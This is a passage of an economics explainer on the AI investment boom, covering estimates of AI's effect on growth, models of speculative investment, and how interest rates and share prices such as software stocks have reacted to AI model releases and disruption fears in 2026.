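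Spending might also understate the gain, because managers may be cautious or may hold back capacity to keep prices high. The GDP figures also leave out any benefit to other industries from cheaper AI.

### A much lower estimate

Economists who study AI task by task have predicted far less growth. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. Economists make this kind of estimate by multiplying the share of work that AI can take over by the percentage it cuts from the cost of that work. For example, if AI took over 5% of the economy's work and made it 14% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7%.

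Wachter and Wachter describe even their moderate scenario as an order of magnitude above such estimates, but its 5% includes the output of all the extra data centres. With capital held fixed, the AI sector's output rises by 93%, which adds about 2.9% to GDP. Compared like for like, the scenario is about four times as high as those estimates.

Even if all of Acemoglu's gain went to the AI sector, the same formula would justify only about $1.0 trillion of investment between 2024 and 2027. The companies had already spent more than that by September 2026. Either they have overspent heavily, or AI will produce a considerably larger gain than Acemoglu expected.

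Wachter and Wachter report that task-based estimates remain far below theirs even with newer data. Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu argued in 2025 that growth from AI could stall if physical work failed to keep pace with cheap intelligence. Elon Musk predicted in May 2026 that the economy would double in five or six years, which is faster growth than in the singularity scenario. Jessica Wachter points to software tasks on which people have become perhaps a thousand times more productive. But even a gain of that size does little for GDP if the tasks are a small part of the economy, so the dispute is largely about how much work AI will take over. Acemoglu made his estimate before most of the recent progress in AI, which is a good reason to think he put that share too low. Wachter and Wachter concede that the boom is visible in investment data but "not yet in productivity data".

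### How a bubble could leave the economy richer

Even if investors are too optimistic, their money may not be wasted. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2025) describes an economy in which temporary overvaluation leads to permanently higher output. High share prices encourage companies to invest, and if they build enough before prices fall, the economy can sustain the larger stock of capital afterwards.

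In his model, AI capital does work that people used to do, and companies combine it with ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. For a while, this prevents the return on extra capital from falling. A growing share of income goes to the owners of capital, who want to save more as they get richer and so accept a lower return. Leaving out a small correction for the cost of installing capital, the economy can settle wherever

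d(K) = δ + ρ/(1 + θK)

Here d(K) is the yearly payout from a unit of capital, ρ is impatience and θ is the strength of the desire to accumulate wealth. The last term is the interest rate, which falls as capital grows.

This numerical example, like Caballero's own, is purely illustrative. Suppose δ is 5%, ρ is 10%, θ is 0.01, and the payout stays at 9% while capital is between 100 and 300. The two sides are then equal at three levels of capital.

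| | Low-capital economy | Threshold | High-capital economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 78 | 150 | 578 |
| Interest rate | 5.6% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Wage (low-capital economy = 100) | 100 | 109 | 151 |
| Workers' share of output | 67% | 57% | 40% |

Investors with accurate beliefs would never raise the capital stock from 78 to 578. At 100, for example, capital returns 9% but its owners require 10%, so they would let it shrink. They will keep building only if they overestimate the return, in this example by at least 2 percentage points until capital reaches 100 and by 1 point when it reaches 125. Beyond 150, they would keep building even with accurate beliefs.

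Meanwhile, investors gradually learn the truth from disappointing returns. If capital passes the threshold before they learn it, share prices fall but the economy continues to grow towards the high-capital level. If they learn it sooner, prices crash and the economy drifts back to where it started.

The model doesn't show which of these is happening now, since Caballero doesn't try to fit it to data. AI hardware also wears out fast. At Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate, less than a third of today's equipment would be left after four years, whereas the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s are still in use. Any gain would therefore last only if companies kept replacing chips after the optimism had faded.

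### What happens to people who buy at the top

Someone who buys shares at the height of Caballero's boom should expect a poor return even if the boom succeeds. The price of a unit of capital eventually returns to the same level, roughly what it costs to build, in both the low-capital and high-capital economies. A buyer who pays 1.4 times that level will lose about 29% of the purchase price, less any dividends received in the meantime. If the boom fails, the price at first falls even further, because companies have more capital than they want to keep.

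These buyers expect a normal return when they buy. If they require 7% and 4 percentage points of that depend on a belief that turns out to be false, they earn 3%. If the boom succeeds, investors as a group end up owning more capital, but they consume less during the boom to pay for it. AI could therefore raise living standards a great deal even if the people who financed it earn less than they expected.

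Workers' share of output falls in this model, but their wages never drop below the starting level, whether the boom succeeds or fails. Wages hold up because Caballero assumes that companies add enough ordinary capital alongside AI to keep each worker productive. All workers in the model are also identical, so none can lose an occupation while others gain. The model is therefore weak evidence against the displacement that Chen's model assumes.

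### Harm to people outside the companies

Spending on AI reflects the revenue companies expect, but they don't count harm to other people unless they have to pay for it. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will bring in revenue worth $120 million. The company will build it whether the harm to everyone else comes to $5 million or $50 million, although in the second case society loses $30 million. Companies also leave out benefits to customers beyond the price they pay, because they don't receive them. Jessica Wachter, who considers herself an AI optimist, says that the growth calculation concerns GDP and "doesn't answer that social welfare question".

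Even a risk of extinction, which would kill shareholders too, would barely affect how much companies invest. With Wachter and Wachter's figures, a 1% chance each year that everyone dies would reduce the capital companies want by only about 4%, because they already require a 15% return and expect their equipment to lose a quarter of its value every year. That reduction is much smaller than the uncertainty from depreciation alone. A manager may also reason that rivals would build the same systems anyway, so holding back would forfeit profits without making anyone much safer.

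## Do long-term interest rates reflect transformative AI?

In the summer of 2026, the 30-year US real interest rate was near its highest level since the 2008 financial crisis. Standard theory predicts high real rates if investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival. But much of the rise came before most investors were paying attention to AI, and long-term rates have tended to fall when the leading laboratories release new models. Economists therefore disagree about whether bond investors expect AI to change much, and in what way.

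### The consumption rule

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, whether people expect it to make them rich or kill them. People save so that they can consume more later. They have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead by then. In both cases they lend less, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

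The pricing equation shows how much more. A safe bond that pays one dollar in a year costs E[M], the average value of the stochastic discount factor. Let δ be the chance that humanity dies out during the year, in which case M is zero. Otherwise consumption grows by g, and the price is

1/(1 + r) = (1 − δ) × (1 + g)<sup>−1/σ</sup> / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is impatience and σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, people's readiness to shift consumption between years. When the numbers are small, this is approximately

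r = ρ + δ + g/σ

In the main example, Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With ordinary growth of 2% a year and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but there was a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be 8%. Real rates in their data have never been above 5%.

Growth and extinction enter the rule in the same way, so a high interest rate cannot tell us whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

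### Why share prices are harder to read

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices because AI could raise both companies' profits and the rate at which investors discount them. If growth is certain and dividends grow as fast as consumption, the price-dividend ratio is 1/(r − g), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. Each extra percentage point of growth raises r by 1/σ points, so faster growth lowers share prices relative to dividends if σ is below one. The table assumes impatience of 3% and no risk of extinction.

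| Elasticity (σ) | Real rate, growth of 2% | Price-dividend ratio | Real rate, growth of 4% | Price-dividend ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 20 | 11% | 14 |
| 1 | 5% | 33 | 7% | 33 |
| 2 | 4% | 50 | 5% | 100 |

Economists don't agree on the elasticity. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists usually set it below one and finance researchers above one, and they cite an estimate of 0.1 from the behaviour of mortgage borrowers. (In one sentence they give the condition the wrong way round, but they correctly conclude that an elasticity of 0.1 would make shares fall sharply on news of faster growth.)

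Listed companies may also miss out on the growth. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine investors who expect transformative AI within a year, but only from OpenAI, whose shares the public cannot buy. In the middle row of the table, the real rate rises to 7% while listed companies' dividends still grow by 2%, so good news about the economy lowers their share prices from 33 to 20 times dividends. This is less of a problem now that Anthropic and xAI's owner are listed. But a government might still take over a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away most of its profits.

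Shares may soar if AI goes well but become worthless if everyone dies, so growing belief in both outcomes could leave share prices unchanged. Under the consumption rule, though, growing belief in either outcome raises interest rates.

### Exceptions to the rule

The simple rule assumes that people know how fast consumption will grow. If they are unsure, they save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. The effect is larger for distant payments because errors in the growth rate compound. If investors have a risk aversion of 2 and their forecast of long-run growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the uncertainty lowers the 20-year real rate by 0.4 points and the 40-year rate by 0.8 points.

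Fear of an AI catastrophe that left survivors would lower interest rates, as disaster risk does in Barro's model, while fear of extinction would raise them. Because these effects could offset each other, interest rates might look ordinary even if investors had a good deal of both fears.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), raises a different objection. Growth brings better goods as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar will buy something much more valuable in the future, people may want to save more even though they expect to be richer. Someone who expects AI to produce a cure for dementia by 2045, for instance, has a good reason to save for it.

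Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep money valuable however rich people become. In that case, expecting rapid growth would not raise interest rates, though expecting extinction still would. They accept that the same would be true if people cared only about how much they consume compared with others, because growth that lifted everyone equally would leave a future dollar as valuable as before.

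### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

Real interest rates have tended to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth, but the relationship is loose. Chow and colleagues used ten-year forecasts for 89 countries from the survey firm Consensus Economics. They took real interest rates from inflation-linked bonds where they could, and otherwise subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also adjusted for the risk of government default.

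In the inflation-linked sample, one extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher, compared with only 0.2 points in the larger sample of ordinary bonds. Chow and colleagues put more trust in changes over time, because errors in measuring default risk affect them less. When expected growth rose by a point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average across their estimates.

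At that ratio, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points, roughly half as much as in their main example. This extrapolates far beyond the data, in which no forecaster expected anything like such a jump. Changes in expected growth also explain at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates, so investors could revise their growth forecasts considerably without the revision being detectable in bond yields.

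Andrews and Farboodi point out that earlier studies, which used shorter-term interest rates or other measures of expected inflation, found a modest or negative relationship between interest rates and growth. Chow and colleagues reply that most of these studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is often a poor guide. Central banks can also slow growth in the short run by raising rates, which produces a negative correlation.

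There is less evidence about extinction, because nobody can measure how its probability has changed. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals who learned that they would live longer or die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies suggest that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond investors think about human extinction.

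### The 2023 conclusion

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument as a blog post in January 2023, when long-term real rates looked low. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a rate of −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and investors could profit by betting that rates would rise. They were most confident that market rates were inconsistent with the shortest forecasts, of ten years or less.

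A short calculation supports that difference in confidence. Suppose that, before a bond pays out, AI has a probability p of either killing everyone or making people so rich that they hardly value the money. The bond's price then falls by a fraction p. If the payment is h years away, the bond's yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/h.

| Chance that the payment becomes worthless | Added to the 10-year rate (percentage points) | Added to the 30-year rate (percentage points) |
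|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Even a 50% chance of transformative AI within 30 years would add only about 2 points to the 30-year rate, compared with 28 points in the example with certain growth. At the end of 2022, the ten-year and 30-year real rates were both 1.6%. If they would have been zero without AI, these rates were consistent with up to a 15% chance of transformative AI within ten years and up to a 38% chance within 30 years. The blog post's argument was therefore stronger for the next decade than for the next half-century.

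Even these limits depend on guessing what rates would have been without AI. The ten-year real rate was below −1% as recently as March 2022, so a baseline of zero may be too high, and a lower one would allow for a larger effect of AI on rates.

Chow and colleagues also roughly forecast growth from the historical relationship between real rates and later growth. The ten-year rate of 1.6% corresponded to American growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade. On the same relationship, the 2.86% rate of late September 2026 would correspond to growth of just under 4% a year, which would be a considerable boom but far below 30%.

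Chow and colleagues have since revised their paper, most recently in June 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the new version still argues that extinction risk and faster growth both raise real rates, and again finds that medium-term real rates are higher where growth is higher. It also discusses how uncertainty can lower rates, and lists models in which AI growth leaves them flat or falling. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, Chow and colleagues now suggest that AI has a large effect on interest rates but an ambiguous one on the equity premium. If so, transformative AI could raise the expected return on shares just by raising the risk-free rate.

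### Why real rates have risen

In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). Real rates then rose quickly. The figures below are yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), the US government's inflation-linked bonds.

| Date | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
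|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | −1.1% | |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Around the end of July 2026 | | Nearly 3% |
| Late September 2026 | 2.86% | |

The figures for mid-2021 and for the ten-year rate in spring 2026 come from State Street. The summer figure comes from DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields*.

AI does not explain the timing of the rise in the ten-year rate very well. About two thirds of the rise since mid-2021 had happened by the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between then and April 2026, the rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, even though AI improved greatly.

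The rise in 2026 has several other possible causes. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows large jumps in real yields after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariff announcement and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* attributes the rise to expansionary fiscal policy, slowing growth and damaged policy credibility. Haver Analytics reports a model in which the growing supply of government debt, which investors will hold only at a higher yield, explains most of the rise in real rates across many countries.

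In May, Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* cited a Bloomberg report that investors expected the five-year real rate to be about 2% five years ahead. The newspaper took this as a sign that AI was driving up long-term rates. That could be right, but the other explanations fit a high rate equally well.

### How yields move when new models come out

To isolate AI's effect on interest rates, economists look at how rates move around specific AI news. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors take transformative AI seriously, these releases should change what they will pay for government bonds, even though the bonds aren't directly connected to AI.

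Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks after an AI model's release. Yields usually began to fall ten to fifteen trading days before the release, possibly because news leaked out, since some outside experts and government institutes had tested some of the models before the public could use them.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, suggesting that progress was faster than people had thought, and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier.

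They ran two tests of whether chance could explain the declines. The first replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. The second kept the release dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days, which allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to each other. The table gives the probability of seeing movements this large if the releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

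| Period studied | Test | All releases | "Faster" releases | "Slower" releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trading days either side | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| 15 trading days either side | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.00 |
| 30 trading days either side | Random dates | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.74 |
| 30 trading days either side | Shifted yields | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.00 |

The evidence is fairly strong over the shorter period and weak over the longer one, in which more unrelated news affects yields. No single release accounts for the result. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but leaving out that date makes little difference. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates does make the result statistically insignificant, which is unsurprising with only 30 dates.

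### What the declines would mean

The consumption rule converts these falls into changes in investors' beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi used inflation-linked bonds to measure the interest rates that investors expected between ten and twenty years ahead, and estimated that these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates. With risk aversion of 2, the rate moves by 2 points for every 1-point change in expected growth. The average release therefore lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 points, or lowered the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points, or did some of both.

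These numbers become implausible when added up over 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, so investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would now expect only about 0.5%, after three years of rapid progress in AI. Alternatively, the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have been at least 2.93% to begin with. But a chance that high would have put long-term real rates near 3% in late 2022, before adding anything for impatience or growth, and they were only 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also find the magnitudes surprisingly large and regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

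A change in the chance of extreme outcomes cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not alter the relative price of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds with the same payment date. Long-term ordinary bonds rose in price compared with inflation-linked ones around the releases. Investors must therefore also have changed their minds about futures in which money still matters, perhaps, for example, by coming to expect lower inflation.

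People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. The blog Marginal Revolution answered "No" to the title question of the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" In the July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may well take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets that have nothing to do with AI. Both readings are defensible because falling yields are evidence that investors care about AI, but in the simplest model they are also evidence against a coming growth explosion or extinction.

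### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that study are closed, meaning only the company that made them can run or modify them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025.

30-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points in the 15 trading days either side of a closed release, and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around an open release. The difference is statistically clear, but the rise around open releases is less certain on its own. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the average effect was close to zero.

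This weakens the case that investors have steadily revised their views about AI in one direction. If open releases raised yields about as much as closed ones lowered them, the large cumulative changes in expected growth mostly disappear. However, when Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, to their own sample, yields still fell around the "faster" releases, but with less statistical significance.

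Open and closed models are similar technology, so it is also strange that their releases should have opposite effects on yields. Björkegren checked whether open models differed because they were less capable, further behind the best models or more often Chinese, and none of these differences explained the result. Movements in the Metaculus forecast didn't explain it either, which casts some doubt on the division between "faster" and "slower" releases. He suggests that investors may care about who will gain from AI. Open models could spread the benefits widely, and more companies might borrow to use them. But with a few dozen releases, he can't rule out that open and closed models happened to come out when yields were moving for other reasons.

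### The natural rate

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", tried to explain why real rates have risen this decade. They studied the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Nobody can observe it, so they estimated it from the prices of inflation-linked bonds, using four models that remove the extra yield investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Some also allow for the difficulty of selling inflation-linked bonds quickly.

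Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI affects this rate. Michael Barr, a governor, expects companies to borrow more to invest in AI and households to save less because they expect higher wages. Both changes would raise the rate. Kevin Warsh, the chair, thinks AI will reduce costs and inflation enough to allow lower rates.

Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the natural rate within three-day periods around different kinds of news. The totals cover the period from the low point of each estimate, in 2020 or 2021, to September 2025.

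| Days included | Change in the natural rate, range of four models (percentage points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +0.96 to +1.47 | +1.16 |
| Around 52 pieces of fiscal news | +0.17 to +0.34 | +0.23 |
| Around 26 dates of AI releases | −0.35 to −0.23 | −0.28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.39 to −0.06 | −0.23 |

News about government deficits accounts for about a fifth of the rise in long-term interest rates. Rates fell around AI releases, so on this evidence the releases did not cause the rise. Most of the rise remains unexplained, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle.

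These short periods avoid much of the unrelated news that could affect Andrews and Farboodi's longer ones, and they give smaller effects. By Christensen and Rudebusch's daily averages, the ten-year real yield fell by about 0.04 percentage points per release. Christensen and Rudebusch also suggest that only part of the fall in yields reflects lower expected interest rates. The yield for the period between five and ten years ahead fell by about 0.63 points in total around the releases, while the natural rate for the same period fell by 0.28. The rest would come from investors demanding less extra yield for holding long-term bonds, a change that the simple consumption rule leaves out.

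But three days may be too short for investors to work out what a new model means. Investors may also learn about AI mostly between releases, from company earnings or from using the models at work. If so, AI could have raised interest rates overall even though they fell around releases.

### Safer bonds and greater uncertainty

If the literal reading of the consumption rule is implausible, yields must fall on good news about AI for some other reason. The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that AI makes American government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make it easier for the government to repay its debt, so investors who are optimistic about AI would accept a lower yield.

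Andrews and Farboodi find little sign in other markets that the AI releases made American government debt safer. The price of insurance against a government default hardly moved around the releases. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell, and the gap between corporate and government yields did not widen around "faster" releases, as it might have if only government debt had become safer. But good AI news might have made companies safer too, which would hide the effect.

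Greater uncertainty could also explain the fall in yields. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* suggests that AI could lower rates for some years because people save more as a precaution, even if it eventually raises growth. But uncertainty about long-run growth should lower distant interest rates more than near ones, as in the earlier example. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates between ten and twenty years ahead fell by roughly the same amount, and concluded that uncertainty played little part.

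None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell on good news about AI but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the estimated chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 points around the "faster" releases, but also by 0.5 points around the "slower" ones.

### Winners who cannot borrow

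The remaining explanation is that AI shifts wealth between people, and that the people who buy safe bonds are not the ones who expect to gain. In models of this kind, interest rates can rise or fall. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete to be wealthy when transformative AI arrives, because wealthier households will receive a larger share of the gains. They therefore accept a lower return on productive capital, and interest rates rise well above that return long before the technology exists.

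Maresca's next model has the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who price safe bonds may lose income and want to save.

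A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose workers consume 70 and owners of AI consume 30. In ten years, workers will consume 60 and owners 90. Everyone has risk aversion of 2 and nobody is impatient.

| Group | Consumption now | Consumption in ten years | Value today of a dollar in ten years | Real interest rate at which they neither save nor borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 70 | 60 | $1.36 | −3.0% |
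| Owners | 30 | 90 | $0.11 | 24.6% |
| Whole economy | 100 | 150 | $0.44 | 8.4% |

If owners can borrow freely, they borrow from workers to spend some of their future wealth now, and the interest rate settles at 8.4%, as the consumption rule predicts for the economy as a whole. If owners cannot borrow at all, workers alone determine the rate, which is −3.0%. The same forecast for AI can therefore produce a high or a negative interest rate, depending on how easily the people who will gain from it can borrow.

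In their original blog post, Chow and colleagues thought unequal gains would have a limited effect. They argued that wealthy people's desire to spend early should dominate because they have more influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would be impossible unless most people benefited. The first argument assumes that people can borrow against future wealth. An AI founder with valuable shares can do that to some extent, but someone who will start a successful company in 2035 cannot.

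In Caballero's model, interest rates also fall because income shifts towards people who save more, but no one has to become poorer. Falling yields therefore aren't direct evidence that investors expect displacement.

If AI news shifts wealth to shareholders, share prices should rise when yields fall. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement around the releases in either the S&P 500 or the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI. This counts somewhat against the explanation, though the gains could have gone to laboratories that were then unlisted. A higher equity premium could also have held share prices down while expected profits rose. Björkegren's results fit the explanation better. In 2023 and 2024, the S&P 500 and the shares of large technology companies did worse around releases of open models than around releases of closed ones, which should enrich their owners more. But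 the estimates were imprecise, and for the S&P 500 the difference disappeared when he included the 2025 releases.

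## How have share prices reacted to the prospect of AI disruption?

When investors have feared disruption by AI, they have mostly sold shares in the companies they expected to lose, so individual shares have moved far more than the market as a whole. The clearest case came in February 2026, when investors began to fear that AI would work well enough to ruin established companies. Earlier warnings about AI shares had mostly been that the technology would disappoint.

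### The February sell-off

On 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork agent automate legal, sales, marketing and data analysis work. By 3 February, shares in software, data and professional services companies were falling sharply, and some investors mainly blamed the plug-ins, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). On 12 February, investors again sold shares in companies that AI might hurt, and the S&P 500 fell by 1.6%, though it was still close to its late-January record, as Choe (2026) noted in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*.

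IBM's shares fell by 13.2% on 23 February, their biggest one-day drop since October 2000. Anthropic had announced that day that its Claude Code tool could help to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. Banks, insurers and governments run COBOL programs on IBM's computers. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that modernising them used to take large teams of consultants several years. If AI makes this work much cheaper, the organisations that pay for it will gain part of what IBM's shareholders lost.

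By then, software shares were about a third below their peak of the previous year, according to an article in The Economist that the Kent Clark Center quotes. But the S&P 500 was almost unchanged from the end of 2025 and just below its record, because other companies' shares had risen.

A modest cut in growth forecasts could explain a fall of a third in software companies' share prices, so the fall does not mean that investors expected the companies to collapse. If investors require a return of 8%, cutting their forecast of dividend growth from 5% to 3.5% a year reduces the price by a third. An equally modest increase in the forecast could reverse the fall.

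### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) online the day before IBM's fall. It is written as a memo dated June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a peak in October 2026.

In the scenario, companies replace white-collar workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut more jobs. Companies keep buying AI despite weak demand because it costs less than the wages it replaces. For example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by 14%. Eventually loans to software companies go bad, and lenders begin to doubt that white-collar borrowers will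 repay their mortgages.

In Chen's model of displacement, dividends rise while households lose income. In the Citrini scenario, profits also rise at first, but the whole market then falls because workers who lost their jobs spend less, so a broad holding of shares would not insure against that outcome.

Citrini Research published the memo on a Sunday and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". The market dipped that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities soon issued a rebuttal.

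In an efficient market, a story with no new facts should not move prices. Perhaps investors had overlooked the argument, or sold because they expected others to sell. The IBM news also came out the next day, so nobody can say how much of the dip the essay caused.

Even a large change in how likely investors thought the scenario was would have been hard to see in the index. A 38% fall from roughly the scenario's peak of 8,000 would leave the S&P 500 near 5,000, about 28% below its level in February 2026. If investors had suddenly raised their estimate of the probability of this by 5 percentage points, the index should have fallen immediately by 5% of 28%, or 1.4%, ignoring dividends, interest and risk aversion. That is not much more than an ordinary day's movement. If investors valued a dollar twice as much in such a slump, the fall would have been 2.8%.

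The rise in share prices later in 2026 is compatible with the scenario, in which the market also rises until October. The index closed at 7,620 on 14 September, not far from the scenario's peak. But investors who expected the crash would have sold in advance, so the rise suggests that most investors thought it unlikely. Bond yields are consistent with this. In the scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds starts to fall from 4.3% in late 2026 as investors foresee weaker consumer spending. The actual yield was above 5% at the start of October.

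### Did the losers recover?

As a group, software shares recovered most of their losses, but some companies' shares did not. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reports that the S&P 500's software and services index lost more than 26% from late January to its April low. Investors feared that companies would use AI to write their own applications instead of paying for subscriptions. By 6 October the index was at its highest since November 2025 and up 5% for the year. Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, reports that one fund of software shares had risen 41% since April.

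Strong results from companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow contributed to the recovery, as did partnerships between software companies and AI laboratories. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast of the sector's earnings growth in 2026 from 13.8% to 20.6%. The change raises expected 2026 earnings by only about 6%, but the index had to rise by 35% to undo a 26% fall. Most of the recovery must therefore have come from investors becoming more optimistic about later years or accepting a lower return.

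By late November, both software and chip shares in the S&P 500 were slightly down for the year, though software had fallen less. The Financial Times, in an article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, describes how investors had turned against chipmakers, their favourites earlier in the year. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, had fallen more than 20% from its peak. Investors also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would lead to a political backlash against data centres.

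Individual software companies' returns varied widely around the averages. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against cyberattacks, were up 72% and 89% for the year, because AI had made such attacks a greater concern. Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30%, and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, was down 58%. Kristina Hooper of the investment firm Man Group told the Financial Times that investors do not know who will eventually gain or lose from AI.

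Several analysts quoted by Jose concluded that the fears had been overdone. They may be right about the speed of disruption, but a recovery within eight months is weak evidence about the following ten years. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expected the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

### Why job losses can raise or lower share prices

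The Kent Clark Center's finance panel was mostly unsure whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of companies with many white-collar employees, and those who took a position mostly disagreed that it would. Weighted by the experts' confidence in their answers, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed, 21% disagreed and 8% strongly disagreed.

One of the experts, Anil Kashyap, thought there were too many possible scenarios to quantify. He added that the Citrini scenario requires large organisations to change much faster than is plausible. That objection is about timing and leaves open what would happen if the same changes took fifteen years.

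Even investors who are certain of an AI boom have good reason to be unsure how it will affect shareholders. Suppose a consulting company has revenue of 100, of which 60 goes to wages, 25 to other costs and 15 to shareholders. If AI lets it do the same work with a third fewer employees, the effect on shareholders depends on how much of the saving competition forces the company to pass on to customers.

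| Case | Revenue | Wages | Other costs | Profit | Customers' saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 25 | 15 | |
| Prices do not change | 100 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| Prices fall by 20% | 80 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Prices fall by 30% | 70 | 40 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

If investors expect these profits to last and still require the same return, the company's value more than doubles if the prices it charges stay the same, is unchanged if they fall by 20%, and drops by two thirds if they fall by 30%. A third of the staff lose their jobs in all three cases. The share price reflects how the company and its customers divide the gains from AI, but not how many workers AI displaces or whether they find other work.

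The last row shows roughly what investors feared for software companies in February. Customers would have gained everything the companies saved on wages, plus 10 of the companies' original profit. Many of those customers are listed companies themselves, which helps explain how software shares could fall by a third while the index hardly moved.

### The September warnings

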